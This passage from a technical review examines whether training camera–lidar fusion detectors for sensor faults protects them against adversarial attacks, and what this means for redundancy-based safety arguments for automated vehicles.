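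Kim and Ghosh then trained AVOD, the detector that Park and colleagues later attacked, to detect cars on KITTI. In every second training step they added strong Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of about 191 for image values on a 0 to 255 scale and 0.15 m for laser point coordinates. The table gives 3D average precision at KITTI's moderate difficulty. The last column gives the lower of two scores, one with a noisy camera and one with a noisy lidar.

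| Training | Clean | Worse sensor noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.7 | 41.8 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Noise in one sensor, alternating | 67.6 | 57.6 |
| Noise in one sensor, MaxSSN | 67.1 | 62.1 |
| Ordinary, with the LEL fusion layer | 67.7 | 54.0 |
| MaxSSN, with the LEL fusion layer | 65.0 | 60.4 |

At KITTI's moderate difficulty, MaxSSN training reduced the drop caused by noise from 30.9 points to 5.0, but it also lowered the score on clean data by 5.6 points. At the easy and hard levels, it lowered the clean score by less than half a point. The LEL layer, which learns to mix a few selected channels from both sensors instead of averaging them, helped even when the training data had no noise.

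Park and colleagues found that their attack on AVOD hid 94% of vehicles before the same kind of noise training and 87% after it. Noise training therefore removed most of the damage from noise but little of the damage from attack. The comparison is loose because each team trained its own detectors and measured a different outcome, and it covers noise, not a missing sensor. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether noise training also protects against attack.

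### Adversarial training with two sensors

If training for benign faults gives little protection, the obvious alternative is to train on attacks. But with two sensors, a network that learns to rely less on one may rely more on the other.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* examines this on 2D detection, where the detector draws boxes in the image. The researchers built two fusion versions of the image detector YOLOv4. The early version adds a depth map made from the laser points to the colour image as extra channels. The late version processes the image and depth map separately and stacks their features shortly before the output. On clean Waymo data, the early version reached an mAP of 36.1 and the late version 35.0, compared with 32.2 for images alone and 23.8 for depth alone. Both fusion versions also withstood attacks on one sensor better than the matching single-sensor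 detector did.

The attacks used in adversarial training could change pixel values by up to 2 steps or move laser points by up to 0.3 m. Some covered the whole input and others only the area inside the boxes around cars, which is closer to what someone with a printed pattern could do. Training on whole-image attacks made early fusion less robust to image attacks, except at strengths where every version failed. Late fusion became more robust, but only to whole-image attacks. Training on lidar attacks made early fusion more robust when all points were attacked, but when only the points on cars were attacked, the version without adversarial training was the most robust.

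Training on one sensor also tended to make attacks on the other more effective. The effect was strongest after whole-image training, which made the detectors much more vulnerable to lidar attacks. This is plausibly because a network trained on many bad images and only good lidar scans learns to depend on the scans. Sensor dropout could have the same effect if developers blanked the cameras much more often than the lidar.

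Training on attacks against both sensors at once avoided much of this harm, but the gain over the original was small. Late fusion still did worse than before under image attacks, and all the jointly trained versions were less robust than the original to lidar attacks inside the car boxes. Kim and Ghosh's theory predicts that joint training also protects against attacks on a single sensor if the two sensors carry similar weight. Real networks may not meet that condition or keep their clean accuracy, which the theory also requires.

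Clean accuracy fell under every variant. The table gives clean mAP on KITTI, where AVOD's score covers only cars.

| Attacks used in training | YOLO, early fusion | YOLO, late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 45.0 | 74.4 |
| Whole image | 41.1 | 40.3 | 68.5 |
| Image, inside car boxes | 44.1 | 42.2 | 70.9 |
| All laser points | 39.8 | 40.3 | 65.3 |
| Laser points on cars | 41.2 | 41.7 | 69.9 |
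| Both sensors, whole input | 42.4 | 40.5 | 67.2 |
| Both sensors, inside car boxes | 44.6 | 42.8 | 71.3 |

On Waymo, whole-image training lowered the early version's score from 36.1 to 20.0. Much of the lost robustness is probably a general loss of detection ability, since a detector that starts at 20 has less accuracy to keep under attack. The researchers attribute the problem to overfitting to an unrealistically strong attacker, and they show a network that drew very large, conservative boxes around cars. The training method may also have contributed, because to save time they trained with a single-step attack, FGSM with a random start, and then tested against the stronger PGD. The Waymo tests used only 202 frames.

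Other teams had better results with 3D detectors. Adversarial training clearly reduced the success of Park's attack on AVOD and of the rooftop attack on MMF. For the rooftop attack, building a new object for every training example would have been too slow, so Tu and colleagues kept one object and updated it five times for each update to the network. They used the same type of attack for training and testing, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. They expected a better way of fusing the sensors to give more general protection.

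### Finding the sensor that disagrees

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, a different group from the one that developed CRMT, built such a fusion rule. Their method leaves the feature extractors as they are and adds a small "odd-one-out" network that compares the features of $k$ inputs. It outputs $k+1$ probabilities, one for each input being the false one and one for all of them being genuine. The fusion layer has $k+1$ parts. Part $e_i$ combines all the features except those of input $i$, and the last part uses everything. The output is their average, weighted by the probabilities $o_i$:

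$$z_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

If the odd-one-out network classifies the camera input as false with high confidence, the other inputs determine the result. Yang and colleagues trained the new parts on attacks recomputed against the defended model, and tested the model against an attacker who knew the defence.

One task was 2D detection on KITTI with three inputs: the camera image, a depth map from the lidar, and a depth map estimated from a stereo pair of images. PGD could change the values of one input by up to 16 on a scale of 256. The table gives average precision for cars at medium difficulty. The first row shows models trained and tested on only the other two inputs.

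| Fusion method | Clean | Image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other two inputs only | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary, features stacked | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| LEL layer, trained on attacks | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Learned gates, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |

The first row is the baseline for the bound. Ordinary fusion missed the bound by 76 to 92 points even though two of its three inputs were accurate. The odd-one-out version stayed within 3.0 to 5.4 points of the baseline. No fusion model in this literature comes closer to meeting the bound under a strong attack. This version lost 2.9 points on clean data and required training only about 3.3% of the model's parameters.

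The method's structure also helps explain what sensor dropout fails to teach a detector. A detector that copes without its camera has in effect learned the parts $e_i$, but it has had no reason to learn $o$, which decides when to use them, because a blank image is trivial to recognise. MoME's router resembles $o$, but its developers trained it on sensor failures. MoME did far worse under crosstalk than with no lidar at all, so the router probably did not recognise the false points as a fault.

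The defence needs at least three inputs, because a disagreement between two does not show which one is false, and a camera–lidar detector has only two. On KITTI, the third input is a stereo depth map, which also comes from cameras. A pattern printed on the road could therefore alter both the image and the depth map, making the lidar the input that disagrees. Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks on one input at a time, and did not test noise, fog or a lost sensor.

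Detecting the false input is also harder when the inputs share less information. On KITTI, the odd-one-out network was right in 93.5 to 98.2% of cases. On kitchen videos, whose images, motion and sound share less information, it recognised only 66.8% of unaltered clips as unaltered.

### Guarantees for several sensors

Defences that withstand current attacks may fail against a better one. A certified defence has a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the output. Two papers from 2024 extend such proofs to several sensors.

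Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, limit the number of elements that an attacker may alter in each input, such as pixels or points, but not the size of each change. Their method draws $k_i$ of the $n_i$ elements of each input at random, asks a network to label the scene from this small sample, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label wins. If the attacker alters $r_i$ elements of input $i$, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

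$$\rho = \prod_i \binom{n_i - r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}$$

Only the other samples can change their vote. In the worst case, all of them switch from the winner to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner's share $p_A$ exceeds the runner-up's share $p_B$ by enough. Apart from a tiny rounding term, the condition is

$$p_A - p_B \;\ge\; 2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose an image and a lidar depth image each have 100,000 pixels, each sample keeps 1,000 from each, and the attacker alters 10 in each. Then $\rho$ is 0.82, and the winner needs a lead of 36 percentage points. Sampling is a form of bounded influence because it limits how many votes any one pixel can affect.

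By the same formula, the guarantee does not extend to a patch of realistic size. If the attacker alters 1% of the image, no lead is large enough unless $\rho$ is at least 0.5. That limits each sample to 68 image pixels, from which few networks could label a scene. Wang and colleagues tested the method on road segmentation, with a camera image and a lidar depth image, and on emotion recognition, and it gave better guarantees than an extension of a single-input defence. The proof covers labels, for a whole scene or for each pixel, but not 3D boxes.

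Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify 3D detection, but against a different kind of change. The attacker may turn the car ahead to any angle within a range, or place it at any distance within a range, and this alters the image and the scan together. The method adds random noise to both inputs many times, with a separate strength for each sensor ($\sigma_x$ for images, $\sigma_p$ for points), and reports the median confidence score. It then checks a grid of angles. Let $M_x$ and $M_p$ be the largest distances from the input at any allowed angle to the input at the nearest grid point. The median score at every angle is at least the lowest score found on the grid, taken at the percentile

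$$\underline{q} = \Phi\Big(-\sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}\,\Big)$$

instead of at the median. If both distances are a tenth of the noise strength, this is the 44th percentile and the guarantee costs little. If they equal the noise strength, it is the 8th percentile. A fine grid is therefore essential. The proof also rests on an assumption about how the inputs change between grid points, which Huang and colleagues checked by experiment but did not prove.

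The comparison in the CARLA simulator covered two fusion detectors, CLOCs and FocalsConv, one camera-only detector and one lidar-only detector. For rotation, the best fusion result was a guaranteed detection rate of 100% and a guaranteed box overlap of 53.23%. The gains over single-sensor models are 25.19% and 53.23% in the paper's introduction, but the largest gain in its abstract is 48.39%, so the exact advantage is uncertain. An advantage for fusion agrees with the empirical finding that fusion helps when both sensors receive consistent data.

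These guarantees hold whether the change is deliberate or accidental, as when a car happens to stand at an awkward angle or a few pixels fail. Neither guarantee covers the faults in the benchmarks, though, since a lost camera changes every pixel. COMMIT also doesn't cover a painted pattern on the car.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on fusion detectors has concentrated on benign damage. Thai and colleagues, for example, added repair modules that correct camera and lidar features inside a frozen detector. On KITTI-C, the modules raised the Focals Conv-F detector's average precision on cars from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow, from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain and from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog. They were trained on randomly chosen corruptions at the three milder severities, so the training minimised average loss, as sensor dropout does. Tu and colleagues used a comparable filter for image features but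 trained it on attacked examples. Nobody seems to have attacked a detector fitted with Thai and colleagues' modules, and an attacker who knows the modules could include them in the search for an attack.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies attacks and, as defences, proposes that future detectors estimate how reliable each sensor is, monitor whether the sensors agree, and change the fusion when one becomes unreliable. It credits filtering and confidence weighting with limiting the harm from false radar data in existing designs.

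*RESBev* is the closest recent candidate for a joint defence, because it tests one added module against both natural corruptions and attacks. Those tests do not show that training for one protects against the other. No 2025 or 2026 paper seems to defend a camera–lidar detector against attack and then measure whether the defence also helps when a sensor fails.

### The experiment that is missing

CMT, MetaBEV, UniBEV and MoME are the obvious detectors to test, since their developers trained them to work with missing or degraded sensors. No published study seems to have attacked any of them and compared it with a version that lacked this training. The most recent attack on fusion detectors, by Cui and colleagues, targeted BEVFusion-MIT and DeepInteraction instead.

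The test needs versions of one detector that differ only in how developers trained them. Attacking CMT and TransFusion would not isolate the effect of training, because the two differ in much more than that. BEVFusion-MIT and SB-BEVFusion are nearly a suitable pair, but Essl and colleagues changed both the fusion rule and the training data. Testing stacked and averaged feature maps, each trained with and without dropped sensors, would separate the two effects. Several training runs of each of the four versions would show how much scores vary by chance. Varying the share of training scenes with a dropped sensor, for example from 0 to 50%, would show whether the damage from attack changes steadily with that share.

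Each version would then face the same tests on the full nuScenes validation set:

- clean data, blank cameras, blank lidar, and a set of graded corruptions
- small changes to every pixel, at several limits so that the scores do not all fall to zero
- patches on objects and on the road, in places that the attacker did not use for optimisation
- false laser points, placed at random and placed by search

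The attacker would have to optimise a new pattern against each version, since a pattern made for one network may fail on another for reasons unrelated to training. The physical part could follow Cui and colleagues, who used 919 object placements in 436 scenes, divided into separate sets for developing and testing the attack. Cheng and colleagues used only two scenes. A lidar-only version would give the baseline for the bound claim, and an adversarially trained version would show how much protection is achievable.

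If the versions trained with dropped sensors lose less accuracy than the others at every attack strength, such training offers some protection, and the bound test would show whether it is enough. If they lose as much, the network has learned little more than to recognise a blank input. They could also lose more, if the network has learned to rely on either sensor alone and so accepts a false object that appears in only one sensor's data.

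A low loss under attack could also mean that the search for a harmful pattern got stuck, as happened with some early defences of image classifiers. To check this, the experimenters could test each version of the network on patterns optimised for the other versions. If one of those patterns does more harm than the pattern made for the network itself, the search has failed and the result doesn't show whether training protects against attack.

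## What the evidence means for safety arguments based on redundancy

Test driving alone cannot show that an automated vehicle almost never misses something dangerous, because it would take far too many hours. Redundant sensors reduce the testing needed if the camera and lidar channels fail independently, because the chance that both fail at once is then the product of their separate failure rates, which are high enough to measure. This argument requires that the vehicle has separate channels and that nothing makes them fail together, and tests with blank or noisy sensors check neither condition.

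### How independent channels reduce the testing

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, sets out the argument in detail. Its target is less than one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Checking that directly would take more than a billion hours, about as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year.

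The paper instead proposes three sensing subsystems, which engineers develop separately and base on different technologies. Each subsystem decides for itself whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority decides for the vehicle. Let $p$ be the highest chance that a subsystem misses a danger in a given hour, or that it reports one that does not exist. The key assumption is that two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together with a probability of at most $c\,p^2$, where $c = 1$ covers full independence. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems are. Three pairs and two kinds of mistake then give

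$$P(\text{mistake}) \le 6\,c\,p^2$$

With $c = 1$, the target allows each subsystem one mistake of each kind in about 77,000 hours. Developers can therefore test each subsystem separately for around 100,000 hours.

This argument is about separate subsystems with a vote at the end. It does not cover feature-level fusion detectors such as BEVFusion-MIT.

The formula also requires $c$ to stay small. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidars, but the paper argues that the errors differ, because a camera tends to miss objects while a lidar tends to report false ones when its pulses reflect off particles in the air. This is only partly convincing, because a lidar can get no points from a black car in the rain, and a camera may miss the same car. The paper adds that the vehicle would slow down when a subsystem is in trouble, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm. However,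 the analysis does not consider an attacker, and an adversarial patch on a clear day would not trigger that slowdown.

### Shared misses and attacks in numbers

In this example, a vehicle has two channels and overlooks an object only if both miss it. The table shows how often this happens for two levels of channel quality. In the rows with attacks, one object in a million is assumed to carry a pattern or shape that hides it from both channels half the time, which adds 5 joint misses per 10 million objects.

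| Assumption | Each channel misses 1 in 10,000 | Each channel misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1% of misses shared | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Independent misses, plus attacks | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1% of misses shared, plus attacks | 1 in 660,000 | 1 in 1.7 million |

If only 1% of the misses have a common cause, the vehicle overlooks a hundred times as many objects as the independence argument predicts. Making each channel ten times better cuts joint misses from independent errors a hundredfold and those from common causes tenfold, but it does not reduce joint misses caused by attacks. Even if only one object in 50 million carried an attack pattern, attacks would cause as many joint misses as independent errors do in the original channels.

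The assumption that $c$ is constant also fails if the subsystems share a fixed fraction of their errors. If 1% of the mistakes are common to two subsystems, they make the same mistake at the same time with a probability of about $0.01p$, so $c$ is $0.01/p$ and grows as the subsystems improve. With three subsystems, each could then make only one mistake of each kind in about 60 million hours, compared with one in 77,000 hours if their errors were independent, which removes most of the saving in test hours.

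Rain and a shared power supply are unintended common causes of failure, but an attacker looks for common causes on purpose. For example, Cao and colleagues printed an object that neither the camera nor the lidar part of a driving system detected.

### Evidence that separately built systems fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases before the experiment.

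Each version then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the versions failed together much more often than independent programs would, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, so different people probably make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

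Neural networks that learn the same task show a similar pattern. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe the overlap with the correlation $\rho$ between two networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with a small probability $p$, both fail with a probability of about

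$$p_{\text{joint}} \approx \rho\,p + p^2$$

The example with 1% of misses shared corresponds to $\rho = 0.01$. Gottschalk and colleagues measured far higher correlations between pairs of small classifiers trained on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10 images. When the two networks learned from the same training images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for CIFAR-10. With separate training images, it fell to about 0.58 and 0.66. Using a different architecture or different starting weights made almost no difference.

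On the letters, two networks trained on separate data each got about 10% of the images wrong. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6.5% of the images, six times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the two networks were most confident, and much lower where they were least confident. Some of the images that both networks confidently got wrong may have had wrong labels. Still, a rule that makes the vehicle cautious when a channel is unsure would not catch confident errors that both channels share.

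Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their results for two image classifiers do not carry over directly to a camera detector and a lidar detector, which are less alike. They also imitated different sensors by showing the networks 3D digits from different directions. This lowered the correlation more than the other methods did, but not enough to give the savings expected from independent networks.

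Those savings are very sensitive to the correlation. In their most favourable scenario, a direct test that an automated vehicle is safer than a human driver needs about 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise the number to 37 billion. A developer also cannot easily prove that the correlation is low enough, because the proof takes about as much data as the direct test. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion for conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

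### One fused network or two channels

These studies compare systems that produce separate outputs, but a feature-level fusion detector produces only one, so it has no pair of failure rates to multiply. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that a single network that fuses all the sensors can only be tested directly. Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, a page that promotes the company's own design, similarly distinguishes complementary sensors, whose data go into a single model of the surroundings, from redundant channels that each build a full model. Mobileye uses one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar together.

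The difference matters most when someone attacks a single sensor. Suppose again that an attack affects one object in a million and works half the time, but that it alters only the camera data. In a vehicle with separate channels, the lidar channel still has to miss the object by itself, which happens once in 10,000 cases, so the attack causes joint misses at a rate of 5 in 100 billion. If the vehicle relies on one fused network and the camera attack defeats it half the time, the rate is 5 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times higher even though the lidar data are equally good.

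A vehicle that reacts whenever either channel reports an object is hard to blind, but an attacker who fools just one channel can make the vehicle brake for nothing. Three channels with a majority vote protect against both problems, provided the attacker reaches only one of them.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a design of this kind. Each sensor channel computes its own safety constraint, and the vehicle switches to a safe fallback trajectory if it violates at least two of these constraints. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a production system that drives the car itself in limited conditions, uses a slightly more complicated version. The paper concludes that each channel must keep its original level of integrity despite the redundancy. This is sensible where attacks are possible, because if an object goes undetected by both camera and lidar, a third channel that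 detects it is outvoted.

Separate channels also need logic to combine their results. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the logic for voting or switching between redundant systems adds its own failure modes, which research on safety algorithms usually neglects. The frustum attack on Baidu's Apollo exploited a merging step of this kind.

### Why failure data do not give the rate of attacks

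The numbers above include an invented attack rate of one object in a million. A developer could try to replace it with a measured rate using the standard calculation, which Gottschalk and colleagues also use, but that calculation assumes that future objects come from the same distribution as past ones. Under that assumption, if a fleet met 3 million objects without an attack, the rate would be below one in a million with 95% confidence.

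That assumption is reasonable for camera failures, because mud gets on a lens regardless of the detector's weaknesses. But an attacker may start at any time, perhaps because someone has published a pattern that works. Copies of the pattern cost little and may fool every vehicle with the same network, so attacks could go from none to many within days. The attacker can also choose a junction where a missed pedestrian is most dangerous.

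In the simulations in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), perception failures have little effect on the accident rate, even though the driving policy is more likely to fail after one. Perception failures are rare in the model, and one causes an accident only if it coincides with a hazard. This result follows from the chosen parameters and may be correct for benign faults. But an attack that hides a pedestrian crossing the road makes the failure coincide with the hazard, so the probability of both is no longer the product of their separate probabilities.

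Average failure rates may not be enough even without attackers. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, now argue that a long average time between failures is necessary but not sufficient. They say developers must also eliminate unreasonable risk and state openly where they draw the line. The announcement does not discuss attacks, but the principle applies well to them. A vehicle that fails whenever it meets a known pattern has a specific defect, which would not be visible in an otherwise excellent accident record.

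### How the standards divide the problem

Separate international standards cover faults, performance limits and attacks. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If developers divide a safety requirement between redundant elements to give each a lower integrity level, they must show that the elements are sufficiently independent, which includes analysing dependent failures and common causes. A fused network that processes data from both sensors is a shared element, so having two sensors at its input is not enough to meet this requirement.

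ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without a fault, from the design's performance limits or foreseeable misuse. One example is a detector that misses pedestrians in fog. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, covers deliberate interference. Under it, developers identify threats and rate how feasible each attack is, for example by the time, expertise, knowledge and equipment it requires. A feasibility rating suits attacks better than a failure rate does, because a developer can estimate how hard it is to print a patch without knowing how often people will do it.

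Blank-sensor tests fit most naturally under ISO 26262, corruption tests under ISO 21448 and attack tests under ISO/SAE 21434. A printed patch is hard to classify because the attacker deliberately exploits a performance limit without breaking into any electronic system. A safety team and a security team could therefore each assume that the other is responsible.

### Whether the rest of the vehicle absorbs the error

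Most of the attack results are for a detector alone, and a vehicle can drive safely despite many detection errors. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that developers should judge redundancy for the whole system, and that the only sensing failures that matter are those that would stop the vehicle from complying with a verifiable model of safe driving. For example, if a detector briefly fails to detect a parked car, the vehicle may behave exactly as before.

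The best evidence for this reply comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They printed stop signs with patterns from three published attacks, filmed them at distances from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often four camera-based detectors recognised the signs in each distance range. They used these rates to drop detections at random in a driving simulator, where the simulated vehicle also had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers. The most effective attack succeeded 71% of the time against the detector, but the vehicle never ran a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph, because the tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

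The 71% miss rate makes this result look more reassuring than it is. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and the detector, YOLO v2, recognised almost no signs beyond 20 m even when they were unaltered. Its average miss rate without an attack is about 66%, so the attack hardly weakened the detector and the vehicle had few additional misses to tolerate.

The simulation also dropped each frame's detection independently of the others, which makes long gaps rare. Suppose a tracker forgets an object after one second without a detection, and the detector runs ten times a second. The table shows how likely the detector is to miss the object throughout a given second.

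| Chance of a miss in each frame | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A tracker thus protects well against an attack that works half the time and poorly against one that works almost always. The figures in the table are correct only if misses in successive frames are independent, the same assumption that redundancy arguments make about sensors. If the misses cluster, because a pattern works best at a certain distance or angle, the tracker protects less well than the table indicates.

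Wang and colleagues then designed attacks with the whole vehicle in mind. They optimised the attacks at the sign sizes a camera sees from the distances that matter for braking. This raised the rate of stop-sign violations by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the earlier attacks had caused none. They tested only cameras, so their results do not show how much a lidar would have helped.

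Planners, like the detectors, can tolerate typical errors but have trouble with errors an attacker chooses. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), a system made up of a 3D detector, a simple tracker and a planner seemed robust to the errors that a BEVFusion detector typically makes on nuScenes. A search algorithm with no access to the planners' internal workings nevertheless found perception errors that caused trouble for two planners in several urban and highway scenarios. The search altered the detector's output directly, so an attacker would still need a pattern or object that produces those errors.

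#### What an end-to-end analysis adds

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, examined 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced how each error could pass from the sensors through detection, tracking and planning to the vehicle's movement. Much of what they found supports the reply. Trackers tolerate occasional misses, so hiding an object requires success in many consecutive frames. To cause an emergency stop, a false object must appear close to the vehicle, where the dense laser scan makes it hardest to fake. Real driving software also contains simple safeguards that research set-ups leave out. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of objects and may not predict the movement of very slow ones, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to drive off would probably fail.

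They also describe how the later stages make an error worse. A tracker fills gaps between detections, so it maintains false objects as well as real ones. A false vehicle at medium range can look harmless in any single frame, but if it moves steadily, the prediction module may predict that it will cut in, and the planner then brakes hard even if the attacker has placed no false points close to the car.

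In one demonstration, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second in nuScenes data. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's track. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the vehicle had no forecast for a car it was still detecting. The team changed the label in software rather than by fooling a real sensor, so the example shows only what would follow from a successful attack.

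Their view of fusion is more optimistic than the experiments on detectors justify. They expect fusion to be a serious obstacle to attacks on one sensor, since a camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from the lidar data, and they assume that an attack succeeds only if the attacked sensor dominates. That describes separate channels well, but AVOD relied mainly on lidar and still missed nearly all vehicles after small changes to the image. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that they reviewed had been tested against sensor fusion, so the literature offers little evidence for checking the assumption. Their analysis is also qualitative and excludes systems in which one network does everything from sensing to driving, which have no separate tracker or planner to absorb an error.

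#### Fallbacks that need a warning

A vehicle can also stop or hand over control when its sensors fail. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* calls the goal a minimal risk condition, such as standing safely on the shoulder of the road. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) shows how much this response matters. It examined redundant sensors for a vehicle that drives without human backup in a defined area. The sensors met every requirement as a whole, but in six cases they did not cover some direction well enough after a fault. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in urban fog after the radars had failed.

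The study then varied how the vehicle responds to a fault. Removing sensors from the design one at a time produced 292 additional gaps in coverage if the vehicle kept driving in a reduced mode after some faults, and 73 if every sensing fault led to a safe stop. An average over all directions, such as mAP, would not reveal such gaps.

These arguments assume that the vehicle detects the fault. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes this explicit in an example where monitors detect extreme weather and component failures, then trigger a takeover or a safe stop. An attacked camera still delivers sharp images on time, so a monitor for broken components does not detect the attack. A fallback can still help if the output of a separate channel conflicts with that of the fused detector, but the protection then comes from that channel, not from the detector's tolerance of missing data.

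### Which tests support which claims

A safety argument usually combines several claims, and a good result in a benign test can support some of them. The table lists the most common claims and the evidence each needs.

| Safety claim | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|
| The vehicle can stop safely after the camera or lidar fails | Blank-sensor tests for each direction around the vehicle, and tests that it recognises the fault |
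| Detection remains good enough in fog, rain or noise | Graded corruption tests, weighted by how often each condition occurs |
| The camera and lidar channels rarely miss the same object | Counts of joint misses in the same scenes, and an analysis of common causes |
| A false image does no more harm than a missing one | Attack tests on the detector in use, or a certified bound |
| The vehicle avoids a collision when detection fails | Simulated or real driving with lasting errors that someone has chosen to be harmful |
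| The vehicle faces little risk from attacks | An assessment of what attacks cost and could achieve, not a record of past failures |

Benign tests are also useful for ruling out designs. A detector that scores zero with an empty lidar scan cannot back up a failed lidar, and no attack test is needed to show that. Like benign tests, attack tests can disprove a claim of robustness but not prove it. Certified bounds can prove robustness, but not yet for patches of realistic size.

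A test without an attacker can support a claim about attacks if the vehicle has a separate lidar detector whose output the camera cannot change, and if the vehicle reacts to every object that detector reports. A false image then cannot hide an object that the lidar detector finds, so the detector's accuracy on ordinary data also limits the harm from hiding objects through the camera. The drawback is that the vehicle stops unnecessarily whenever the lidar detector reports something that is not there. A feature-level fusion detector's score with a blank camera gives no such limit on the harm from an attack.
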